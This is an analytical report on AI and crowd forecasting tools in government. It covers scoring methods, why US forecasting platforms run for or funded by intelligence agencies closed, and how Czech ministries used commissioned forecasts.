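# AI forecasting tools in government: what was built, what policy teams wanted, and whether policy changed

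## What is an AI forecasting tool, and where would a policy team use one?

An AI forecasting tool is software that takes a question about the future, such as whether a parliament will pass a certain law by a given date, and returns a probability. The most capable ones today, called AI forecasters, combine a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with search and other software to gather evidence on the question and estimate the probability.

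People were interested in such numbers before the software existed. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts, and later checked which came true. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better and named them superforecasters. The term now refers to people whose forecasts have scored among the most accurate in large tournaments. Governments built their own forecasting websites, hoping for similar accuracy.

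By 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with people. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters finished the summer 2026 season on the forecasting website Metaculus ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

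The phrase "AI forecasting" has two meanings, and *Algorithmic Forecasting*, a topic page on the EA Forum, warns against confusing them. One is using AI to forecast anything, such as elections, wars or interest rates. The other is forecasting the course of AI itself by any method, including human judgment alone. This report is about using AI to forecast AI. Officials who must decide what to do about AI can now ask an AI system what AI will be able to do next year, or how likely a certain kind of accident is.

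Good results on elections and interest rates do not show whether a tool's forecasts of AI progress deserve trust. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field in which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress year after year. One of his examples is the 5% chance they gave, in summer 2026, to AI solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) within the year. Some experts he cites deny that there is anything to explain.

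### Questions, probabilities and scores

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) divides forecasting into two types. Time-series forecasting uses a statistical model to extend a data series, such as monthly inflation. Judgmental forecasting estimates a probability by weighing mixed evidence, such as what happened in similar cases, what the people involved have announced, and what has changed since last week. Most questions about AI policy require judgmental forecasting because there is no long series of past events, such as AI treaties, to extend.

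To score a judgmental forecast, forecasters need a written rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes. They call this rule the resolution criteria. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) starts with a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. "Will it succeed?" has no clear answer, so Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. Halving the rate could mean half as many colds or half as many people catching a cold in a given year, and a ministry that funds a project to achieve one may not get the other.

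Calibration, one of two common measures of forecast quality, is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If one bill in ten becomes law, someone who gives every bill a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the minister decide which bills to watch.

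The Brier score, the more common measure, penalises that kind of emptiness too. For each question, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the gap between them, and average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer three questions.

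| Question | Outcome | Anna | Anna's squared gap | Ben | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a named laboratory release a new model by July? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will parliament pass an AI bill by July? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will a second country adopt the same safety test by December? | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.097 | | 0.218 |

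Ben came closer on two of the three questions but still scored much worse, because squaring the errors heavily penalizes a single confident miss. His forecasts were little more useful than no forecast at all. But three questions are too few to judge either forecaster. If the second country had not adopted the test, Anna would have scored 0.163 and Ben 0.018, and Ben would have looked like the better forecaster. Serious comparisons therefore need many questions.

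Forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The first term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, or 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

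*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published ForecastBench Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. Such scores mean little when compared across different sets of questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones. ForecastBench now adjusts for difficulty and reports an index. The research group Epoch AI explains that 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. In October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, so even the best forecasters were closer to an uninformed guess than to a perfect score. Harford notes that a person would score 68.9 by putting 68.9% on the right answer every time. That equals a Brier score of about 0.097, the same as Anna's.

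### Six kinds of tool

Policy teams already had many ways to forecast before AI tools arrived. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* lists markets, scenario planning, tabletop exercises, early warning systems and red teams among the methods available to diplomats alone. Six kinds of method matter most for the rest of this report.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Rough cost and speed |
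|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Traders' bets on whether an event will happen | A price that readers treat as a probability | Free to read and quick to move, but only for questions that attract traders |
| Forecasting platform | Probabilities and written reasons from many people | A combined probability, the reasons, and a track record for each person | Staff to run it and write questions; typically days or weeks for a crowd to form |
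| Paid panel | A precise question and a fee | A probability with reasons, from people with proven records | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars; weeks (Alexander) |
| Statistical warning model | Past data, such as counts of violent incidents by district | A risk score for each place and period | Specialist work to build and maintain; cheap to run again |
| AI forecaster | A question in ordinary words | A probability, reasons and a list of sources | About $8 and five minutes (Alexander) |
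| Scenario exercise | A group of people, a set of trends and the main uncertainties | Several described futures, normally without probabilities | One day to several months |

The $8 is what one blogger paid one company for one query, and it excludes the time an official would spend wording the question and checking the 212 sources that came back. The price of a human panel is also uncertain. Alexander's July essay put it at "tens of thousands of dollars", but by November that had become "thousands". The AI query is still so much cheaper that these errors hardly matter. A ministry would hire a panel for a handful of questions a year, whereas an official can put a question to an AI forecaster while reading the morning's news.

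Market prices can mislead governments because traders profit from any mismatch between a question's resolution criteria and what a sensible reader would take it to mean. A price can therefore accurately predict the resolution without answering the question as readers understand it. Platforms depend less on money and more on goodwill, and they have become harder to distinguish from panels. Metaculus, for example, also offers private instances of its site and its own professional forecasters, according to the menu of services beside Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

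Unlike the other five, scenario exercises test a team's plans against scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) builds four scenarios for British officials from two uncertainties: whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, and whether nations are open or closed. Participants then ask how a policy would fare in each, without having to judge which is most likely. The same office's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) contrasts this with forecasting models, which project past trends forward and grow less reliable over longer periods as the system behind the trends changes. The toolkit estimates that testing a policy against ready-made scenarios takes 4 to 16 people one full day, and that building a shared vision of the future from scratch takes several months.

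One argument is that the workshop is valuable mainly because participants spend the day thinking. Harford compares buying a forecast from a machine to having a language model write one's essay, since the result may be excellent but the person who requested it has missed the thinking. If that is right, policy teams that use AI forecasters to save time and money miss thinking they need to do. The counterargument is that few teams can spare a day for a workshop.

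### What a policy team does, and who reads it

A policy team is the group of officials who analyse an issue and draft options for a minister or agency head. Britain, where this work is unusually well documented, has over 34,000 people doing it, according to the Policy Profession's *About us*. They spend much of their week writing. Jary and Bryant-Smith's *Working with Ministers* (2015), a handbook for officials, covers submissions (the formal papers that ask a minister for a decision), briefings, replies to letters, answers to Parliamentary Questions and speeches. All of these may end up in the red box, which holds the papers a minister works through at night or over the weekend. Most ministers are not experts in their department's subject, and they do much of this reading very early or very late, when they are tired.

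Senior officials, the minister's private office and special advisers, who are political appointees, see a paper before the minister does, and any of them may send it back. In the Institute for Government's guide *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, one former adviser recalls receiving 30 to 50 submissions a day, and another recalls about 80 decisions a night. These figures are from memory, but they suggest that a reader may have little time to consider a percentage partway through a paper.

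The UK Civil Service's *Policymaker perspectives on reform* (2020) drew on research with 178 policymakers and identified 16 elements of policymaking, including noticing a threat, gathering evidence, identifying solutions, ministerial sign-off and evaluation. The participants said that these elements overlap and repeat, and that most work begins as a reaction to public pressure, a new minister's interests or a decision taken elsewhere. They also said that evaluation, where it happens, often comes about five years later, when the officials responsible have moved on. This timing is a poor fit for forecasting, because people come to trust forecasts by seeing how earlier ones scored. An official who commissions a five-year forecast will probably be in another job by the time the outcome is known.

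### Where a probability could enter

A numerical forecast might help a hypothetical team responsible for protecting hospitals from cyberattacks that use AI at four or more points in its work.

To spot risks, the team could list fifty events that would worry it and run them all through an AI forecaster every Monday, for about $400 at Alexander's price, looking for any whose probability had jumped, say from 4% to 15%. A panel of human forecasters would be too expensive to use this way. But somebody must first think of the fifty events. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former Treasury official who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, reports that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at.

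A policy team also has to rank risks. A 10% chance of a £50 million loss is an expected loss of £5 million, while a 2% chance of a £1 billion loss is an expected loss of £20 million, so the less likely event deserves attention first. The forecast supplies only the probability, and the estimate of the loss may be much less reliable.

Comparing options is harder. The team would like to know how likely a serious attack is if ministers order security audits, and how likely it is if they don't. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. They can mislead the team about whether audits work. If ministers order audits only when hospitals are already under threat, attacks can be more common in years with audits even though the audits help. The team needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much the audits themselves would change the risk. Nobody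 can check a causal forecast directly, because only one of the two futures will occur.

Finally, a policy team can use a probability as a trigger for action. If a precaution costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £40 million, it is worth paying for once the chance of the loss passes 2/40, or 5%. The team could agree that threshold in advance and act when the forecast crosses it. It would then make the same decision at 50% as at 60%, but a forecast of 3% when the true chance is 8% would lead it to skip a precaution worth paying for. By the formula above, that error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. A tool could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard and still be unreliable on the rare, severe events for which governments set triggers.

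At any of the four points, the number may matter less than the discussion it starts. The former Treasury official says the benefit comes when two people in the same room find that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart, a disagreement they had missed while using words like "likely" and "could". This requires a question that the team is actually asking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for US intelligence, would have readers help write the questions and would put the answers into briefings they already receive.

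### Five steps from access to outcome

Someone who says a forecasting tool "worked" in government may mean any of five things, each harder to show than the one before. The first is access, meaning that officials can open the tool, which a count of licences or log-ins will confirm. The second is use, meaning that officials bring the tool into their real work by commissioning questions or citing the answers in papers. In this report, "uptake" means regular use of this kind, not attendance at a demonstration. The third is changed belief, as when the hospital team thought an attack unlikely but changed its mind after reading the forecast. Outsiders can verify this only if somebody wrote down the earlier estimate. The fourth is a changed decision, meaning that the team or its minister chose something they would not have chosen without the forecast. The fifth is a changed outcome, meaning in this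 case that the attack failed because of that choice.

Evidence quickly becomes scarcer higher up the ladder. Log-ins leave records, but the only evidence that a tool changed a decision is the testimony of people who were there, and they may have reasons to overstate or omit the tool's role. The Government Office for Science acknowledges the same problem with its own scenario work, warning officials that proving its impact after the event "will be hard". Not all practitioners agree that a changed decision is the right test. The former Treasury official counts a memo that gives the same advice as before as a success if structured reasoning went into it and exposed hidden risks. On the ladder, that memo counts as use, and perhaps as changed belief.

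## Why did the forecasting platforms built for governments close?

In the 2010s, governments that wanted accurate probabilities had to get them from crowds. The United States, and later Britain, set up forecasting platforms where thousands of analysts, officials and volunteers answered questions about wars, elections and technology. The classified American platform lost its funding in 2020, after no agency would take charge of it. A public one passed through three institutions and ended up at the research organisation RAND. It had closed by August 2026, and RAND has not said publicly why. There is no good evidence that either platform closed because its forecasts were poor.

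### The tournaments

The case for using crowds to make forecasts came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, several research teams competed to forecast geopolitical events in tournaments run by IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE). Each team asked its participants for probabilities and designed an algorithm to combine them. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

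*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) attributes the team's success to three practices. The team trained people to resist common biases and start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), and it had them work in groups. Most importantly, its algorithm identified the most accurate people, the superforecasters, and gave their answers more weight.

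The main result was that volunteers from the general public, organised in this way, out-forecast a prediction market open only to intelligence analysts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of secret information, because the two groups also answered in different ways. ACE's participants typed in a probability, whereas the analysts had to move a price by trading.

The agencies adopted little of this. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to analysts, which had improved accuracy beyond the gain from combining forecasts. But Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes, and none had heard of any attempt to include the tournament forecasts in a finished intelligence report.

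### The classified market

The analysts' market, called the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, opened in 2010. IARPA ran it with the office responsible for analytic standards under the Director of National Intelligence. Analysts bought and sold shares in events such as a North Korean nuclear test. They traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest. A share was worth 100 points if the event happened, so a share trading at 60 implied a chance of about 60%.

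A comparison published in 2018 found the market more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. Mandel (2019) replied in *Too soon to tell* that the evidence did not yet support that conclusion. Such comparisons are hard to do fairly because reports often express likelihood in words. Someone has to convert the words into numbers before scoring them, and a careless conversion can make a good report look bad. The traders were also intelligence analysts, no better informed than the people who wrote the reports, so any advantage the market had came from the way it combined their judgments.

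IARPA develops methods and then looks for a "transition partner", another agency that will run the successful ones. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the intelligence agencies, took over the market but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their remit, and funding expired in 2020. The account of the handover comes from a single anonymous interviewee, as does the estimate that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market over its whole life, or no more than about two a year. Even five times as many would be few for a system that collected about 190,000 forecasts.

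### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it, along with people from several allied countries. They had to rely on public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an *Economist* article which the University of Pennsylvania reposted, covered the platform's first year. It reported that 1,300 people had made forecasts but only about 200 took part regularly each month.

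The platform belonged to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government official whose office works on the quality of analysis across the British intelligence community. In February 2023 the platform began an exchange with INFER, an American platform, and both posted the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet. INFER (2023) announced that the two teams would look for disagreements and early warnings. At the end of the year, INFER's *Looking back* (2023) reported that the exchange had produced "comparative insight", but gave no examples and named no official who had used it.

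Cosmic Bazaar may still be running. The British government does not appear to have announced a closure, but public information about the platform runs out after 2023. This gap is unfortunate because a British success under a permanent owner would be the obvious comparison for the American failures.

### From Georgetown to Maryland to RAND

The best-documented American platform began as Foretell at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It then became INFER, and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The company Cultivate Labs built and ran the site.

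Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In September 2021 it granted a University of Maryland laboratory almost $8 million over two years to develop two platforms (Open Philanthropy, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*). INFER opened in 2022 with a public site, and its founders hoped to add classified government sites later. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced that it was taking over INFER, it mentioned this hope but no existing classified site. INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and the State Department among the organisations it supported, but didn't name any particular office.

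INFER tried hard to ask questions that officials cared about. In workshops with experts from inside and outside government, its staff broke strategic issues into measurable signs that a crowd could forecast. For Iran's nuclear programme, one sign might be the size of a uranium stockpile on a given date. INFER sent analysts periodic reports on how the forecasts had moved, and a heatmap showed which direction each sign was pushing the issue. By 2023 it was also using language models to summarise the forecasters' reasons so analysts could skim them. INFER did similar work on disruptions to the supply of computer chips.

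In one of its better-described successes that year, INFER put the same questions about AI, mass media and misinformation to its crowd and to people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. The two groups differed sharply over the immediate risks, and INFER says this contributed to the discussion at the event. If so, the forecasts were useful for exposing a disagreement, which the former Treasury official quoted earlier thinks is what they do best. INFER did not report whether anyone there changed their mind.

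RAND took over the platform in February 2024 and relaunched it that September. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, and a group of 50 "Pro Forecasters" who consistently beat the wider crowd. RAND hired six of them to work alongside its analysts. The overview describes work on Russian disinformation in Germany, African security and China's chip industry, plus questions about global hotspots and Chinese AI for an unnamed US government client. Its claims of influence are mostly about future use. Researchers "plan to use" the African forecasts in commentaries, and the chip forecasts "will help inform" proposals. The government client was using its forecasts to raise awareness of unlikely but severe events. RAND does not name any decision that the forecasts changed.

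The chip project is the most relevant to AI policy. RAND wanted to know when China would be able to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, because US export controls on such equipment are meant to slow China's progress in AI. It put the question to an outside crowd and to a panel of experts. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the results, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), both groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd. Some of the forecasts were for 2030, so only part of that comparison can be based on known outcomes.

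In a May 2025 brochure, RAND (2025) said the RAND Forecasting Initiative aimed to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions". The site was still in use on 4 December 2025, when one forecaster entered an answer listed in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. By 1 August 2026 the initiative had replaced the site with a read-only archive and a notice that the programme "has concluded", without giving a date or reason. RAND's web page for the division responsible still listed a director of the initiative in late July, though such pages are often out of date. The site therefore closed at some point between December 2025 and August 2026, and any account of why is an inference.

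### Plenty of forecasters, few readers

The platforms easily attracted forecasters. The figures below come from Samotin and colleagues, the *Economist* article, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive.

| Platform | Years | Forecasters | Forecasts | Questions | Reason given for closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified US market | 2010–2020 | 4,300 | About 190,000 | Unknown | No agency took it over; funding expired |
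| Cosmic Bazaar | 2020 to at least 2023 | 2,000 by 2023 | Over 10,000 in the first year | 30–40 open at once | No known closure |
| RAND's platform (archive of seven seasons) | Closed by August 2026 | 3,433 | 200,901 | 409, of which 298 scored | None |

The RAND archive averages nearly 500 forecasts per question and contains 183,752 written rationales, so forecasters usually explained their reasoning. That is strong participation for a volunteer website, but it is almost no evidence of whether a policy team used the results.

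Thousands of analysts took part in the classified market, which complicates the theory that intelligence staff had no incentive to do so. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees explained that they found it enjoyable. But analysts rarely cited the market in their own reports, and some of the reasons that interviewees offered fit this pattern. The market gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as a senior one's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. Managers may have feared a numerical record of their mistakes. The market's output was also awkward to cite under the rules for documenting sources in finished reports.

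The researchers classed answers from 15 of the 25 interviewees as bureaucratic politics, which covers both poor incentives and the lack of a responsible office. Fourteen interviewees pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and two a lack of transparency. These counts are limited evidence of why the platforms closed. The researchers found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and they based the counts mainly on answers to a question about how to make future programmes last. Advice for future programmes, such as finding a powerful sponsor, does not necessarily explain why earlier ones failed.

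### Were they asking the wrong questions?

In a memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, the Federation of American Scientists argues that IARPA's tournaments asked the wrong questions. IARPA wanted to measure how accurate crowds were, so it needed many questions that staff could write quickly and score without argument, and the questions were less relevant to policy. The Federation also argues that efforts to bring forecasting training and numerical probabilities into intelligence analysis failed largely because of internal politics.

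The complaint about questions is convincing when applied to the tournaments. Samotin and colleagues heard the same complaint about forecasting platforms in general. One interviewee thought the platforms' promoters had aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful", and another said that high-stakes foreign policy choices seldom depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. The trigger calculations in the previous section suggest that the second claim is too sweeping. But someone has to find the decision for which the difference matters, and tournament organisers had no reason to do so.

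The memo is weaker as an explanation for the closures. Its main remedy is to involve officials in writing the questions, but INFER was already holding workshops for that purpose in 2023, and the platform still closed. The workshops may have come too late or involved the wrong officials, and INFER's own reports are the only evidence of how well they worked. A trial in which Czech ministries commissioned forecasts is a better test of the remedy.

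The platform's last owners seem to have agreed that relevance was still a problem. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a paper from the RAND initiative and Metaculus, proposes that teams first write scenarios, then identify what drives each one and turn those drivers into forecasting questions. Teams would keep the questions whose answers could most affect a decision and feed the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios. An online summary of the paper describes crowd forecasts on narrow questions as "not that useful in isolation". *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods. Both papers came out in the year RAND shut the platform, so it was evidently still interested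 in forecasting.

### Who was supposed to want the forecasts?

The best-supported explanation for the end of the classified market is that no agency was responsible for introducing new analytic tools across the intelligence community. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." In a companion set of interviews, Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania centre, also lists "bureaucratic location" first among the challenges.

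The market lasted ten years without a secure owner, so a platform can survive for some time without one. But it then has nobody to defend it when its budget comes up for renewal. Many interviewees believed that one senior official could have changed this, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Analysts would then have had a reason to cite it.

RAND's platform did have a powerful supporter in Jason Matheny, RAND's president when it took over the platform. He had previously worked at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. He worked at three of the institutions that ran crowd forecasting, all except Maryland, though this may be partly coincidence. But the interviewees wanted someone senior enough to demand forecasts, and a research institute's president can only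 offer them to a minister or an agency head.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence become the missing customer by commissioning a new pilot from an experienced research centre. It named the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a candidate, but the initiative no longer existed by August 2026.

### The money

The classified market lost its funding because it had no owner. At RAND, a lack of money may have directly caused the closure. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a gift of $3.4 million over two years, made in August 2024 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which Matheny allocated to the platform. Counted from then, the two years end in August 2026, and the closure was on record that month.

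The same funder, Coefficient Giving, announced on 25 February 2026 in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. The fund was inactive by 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. It could therefore have renewed RAND's funding, but neither organisation has said whether RAND asked.

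Judging by the dates, this is the most likely immediate cause, but it does not explain why nobody else paid. In December 2024, RAND had planned to expand its work for "government sponsors". The two known grants total about $11.4 million, a small sum for the American defence and intelligence agencies. If those agencies had come to depend on the forecasts, one of them could have kept the site open. The simplest reading is that philanthropists funded the service hoping government would come to want it, and government did not want it enough to take over the funding.

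### Did AI make the crowds redundant?

AI cannot explain the 2020 closure, because no AI system could compete with good human forecasters then. The timing makes AI a more plausible factor in the RAND closure. The Forecasting Research Institute reported parity between AI systems and superforecasters in July 2026, within weeks of the first record of that closure. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how fast opinion changed. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close.

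The human crowd also cost far more per question than an AI forecaster. The two grants come to about $28,000 for each of the 409 questions in RAND's archive. That figure is crude, since the Maryland grant covered two platforms and there may have been other funding. But Alexander paid $8 for an answer from an AI forecaster, and no plausible correction would close a gap that large. Anyone deciding in early 2026 whether to pay for two more years of a human crowd would have had reason to hesitate.

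However, the funder, Coefficient Giving, was cutting back on AI forecasting as well as crowd forecasting, which does not fit a simple switch from people to machines. It had been inviting proposals for AI forecasting tools when it wound down the fund, and it told applicants to expect fewer awards than it had planned. RAND has not mentioned AI as a reason for the closure.

Forecasts from a crowd of officials can also show what the Pentagon and the State Department each believe, which an AI's forecast cannot. The Federation of American Scientists wanted agencies to forecast together partly so that they would discover where they disagreed, and so that staff could raise doubts they might not voice in front of their superiors. AI also doesn't solve the problem these platforms had for fifteen years, which was finding officials who would use an accurate forecast. AI has made forecasts far cheaper,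 but the analysts who left the classified market's forecasts out of their reports could already get them for free.

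## What did Czech ministries do with forecasts made to order?

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, invited officials to commission forecasts on subjects of their choice, then tried to find out what the officials did with them. It ran the project, FORPOL, with the forecasting website Metaculus. A fund linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, paid for it. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* (2023) is the think tank's own account of the results.

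FORPOL used human forecasters, and none of its published topics was AI. It is still relevant to AI tools because an AI forecaster would replace only the middle step, when a crowd spent three weeks on each set of questions. Officials would still have to decide what to ask and find a use for the answer. FORPOL also had officials help write the questions, which was the main remedy the Federation of American Scientists proposed for American forecasting.

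### From first meeting to follow-up

The think tank had already run a forecasting tournament, OPTIONS, in 2021, because it saw a lack of reliable forecasts about Covid-19. The tournament used software from Cultivate Labs, the company that built INFER's site. Czech Priorities (2022) reports that 848 people registered, 534 passed a compulsory training session and 238 completed all four ten-day rounds. Public bodies, including the national cyber security agency, helped define the 24 short-term questions. The tournament produced a team of 60 proven forecasters.

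FORPOL's organisers approached officials one by one. They avoided foreign policy and intelligence, the fields where the American and British platforms operated, partly because they knew more senior officials in other parts of government. They began work with each partner by holding several scoping meetings on what it needed, what obstacles it faced and how it might use a forecast. They learned to discuss those needs before explaining what a forecasting question should look like. A workshop then turned the topic into two to four questions.

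The questions went onto a private, Czech-language section of Metaculus, where forecasters debated and answered them for three weeks. The partner received a written report with the combined forecasts and the main factors behind them, followed by a meeting to plan how to use it. The organisers sometimes drafted the emails officials would use to share the results with colleagues.

Czech Priorities listed 15 partners in March 2023, nine of them sections of six Czech ministries. Their topics included housing for Ukrainian refugees, the demand for teachers, the fading of Covid-19 and the future of industry. The other partners included the Slovak finance ministry, the state research funder, a polling agency and a political party's institute. By the end, the project had produced 54 questions and 16 reports for 16 institutions or departments.

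An average of 72 forecasters took part, but the number active each week fell from about 160 to about 40 over the six months. The organisers blamed the tournament's length, the difficulty of the questions, and the many questions that would not resolve in time to be scored. The narrow questions most likely to affect a decision also discouraged forecasters because they took so much research. People who already knew the subject wrote most of the rationales. AI could help a great deal with narrow questions, since it can research forensic experts in Czech courts as readily as an American election.

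The organisers also held two online consultations with subject experts. Some of the experts they approached refused to give probabilities or argued that nobody could. Involving experts probably did little to raise the direct partners' trust in the forecasts, but having respected names on a report helped when a partner showed it to another department that knew nothing about forecasting.

### A handful of partners acted

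Czech Priorities estimates that only about a quarter of promising leads completed the process. This could mean that the 16 partners were what remained of about 64 leads, or that only about four of the 16 partners finished.

By September 2023, a handful of partners had acted on their reports, and the organisers describe two cases. One concerned foreclosures, a topic the labour ministry had chosen. About 6% of the Czech population had debts in arrears, and officials were redesigning the debt relief process with too few staff and under heavy lobbying. Officials in that position could well welcome an independent estimate, but the organisers do not report what the forecast was or what the officials changed because of it.

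In the other case, the Slovak finance ministry asked for the probabilities of outlier scenarios for the European economy, to help calibrate judgments it had already made. This was a modest, sensible use, because the ministry had its own view to compare with the crowd's. The organisers do not report whether it revised that view. Both cases count as use on the five-step ladder from access to outcome, and there is not enough evidence to place either one higher.

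Other partners told the organisers that they had worked the forecasts into their wider policymaking, but the organisers say they had not seen "any actual evidence of it". This admission makes the few successes they report more believable. However, the organisers were judging their own project and wanted forecasting to spread. They also published six months after the tournament ended, which is early to look for changes in long-term strategy.

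FORPOL had no comparison group either. Partners attended meetings and a workshop, and received several pages of analysis and help planning their next steps. Any of these could have prompted them to act. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, the organisers would have had to give similar officials the same help without the probabilities.

### The refugee forecast

Czech Priorities' most striking success came before FORPOL. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the think tank's forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would reach the Czech Republic. The think tank used their forecast to create scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals for a study with PAQ Research, a Czech social research organisation. Czech Priorities says several ministries used the study to design housing, education and employment programmes at a time when widely circulated estimates were in the tens of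 thousands. More than 430,000 people had arrived by the end of the year.

The outcome fell between the two scenarios, but it is unclear how much credit the forecasters deserve. The study, PAQ Research and Czech Priorities' *Integrace ukrajinských uprchlíků v ČR 2022+* (2022), came out on 16 March. Its annex on the scenarios cites the UN refugee agency, three named experts and past wars, but does not mention a forecasting crowd. The researchers took the share of people who had fled each past war, applied it to Ukraine's population, and assumed that 7.5% of the refugees would come to the Czech Republic. This simple arithmetic was enough to show that tens of thousands was too low, because it implied 182,000 arrivals based on the war in Iraq, 330,000 based on Yugoslavia and 1.23 million based on Syria.

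The crowd may have helped the researchers choose 300,000 and 500,000 from that very wide range. But the study gave officials these figures as low and high scenarios, without probabilities, and cautioned that arrivals could exceed even the high one.

Any advantage over the lower estimates was also short-lived. By 31 March the country had granted temporary protection to more than 250,000 people, according to the Czech government's *Stanovení strategických priorit vlády ČR ke zvládání uprchlické vlny* (2022), a strategy dated 13 April. An official who had expected tens of thousands would have learned that this was too low within about two weeks of the study's publication, though two weeks can matter in a crisis. The strategy used scenarios of 250,000–300,000, 500,000–600,000 and one million refugees. Its section on scenarios derives them from the possible course of the war and does not credit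 the study. The first two resemble the study's scenarios, which could be a sign of influence, but the lowest was also the number of refugees already in the country.

The study as a whole probably had more effect than the forecast behind it. Staff from the ministries responsible for regional development, education and labour had advised on it, so it could reach people already working on the problem. PAQ Research's *Ukrainian refugee integration* (2023), a review by the study's co-author, found that some of the study's recommendations had been carried out. For example, the state increased its support for households that took refugees in, and most refugee children joined Czech classes instead of separate Ukrainian schools. The number of arrivals mattered for budgets, since the study estimated that a year of extra support in primary schools would cost 1.2 to 2.1 billion crowns, depending on how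 many refugees came.

### Why interest seldom became use

Czech Priorities concluded that finding officials eager to try forecasting was usually easier than keeping them involved. The organisers found that a forecast had to feed into analysis or strategy already under way. The incentive to use it was usually too weak if the topic was only generally useful, or if the partner wanted support for an argument it was already making.

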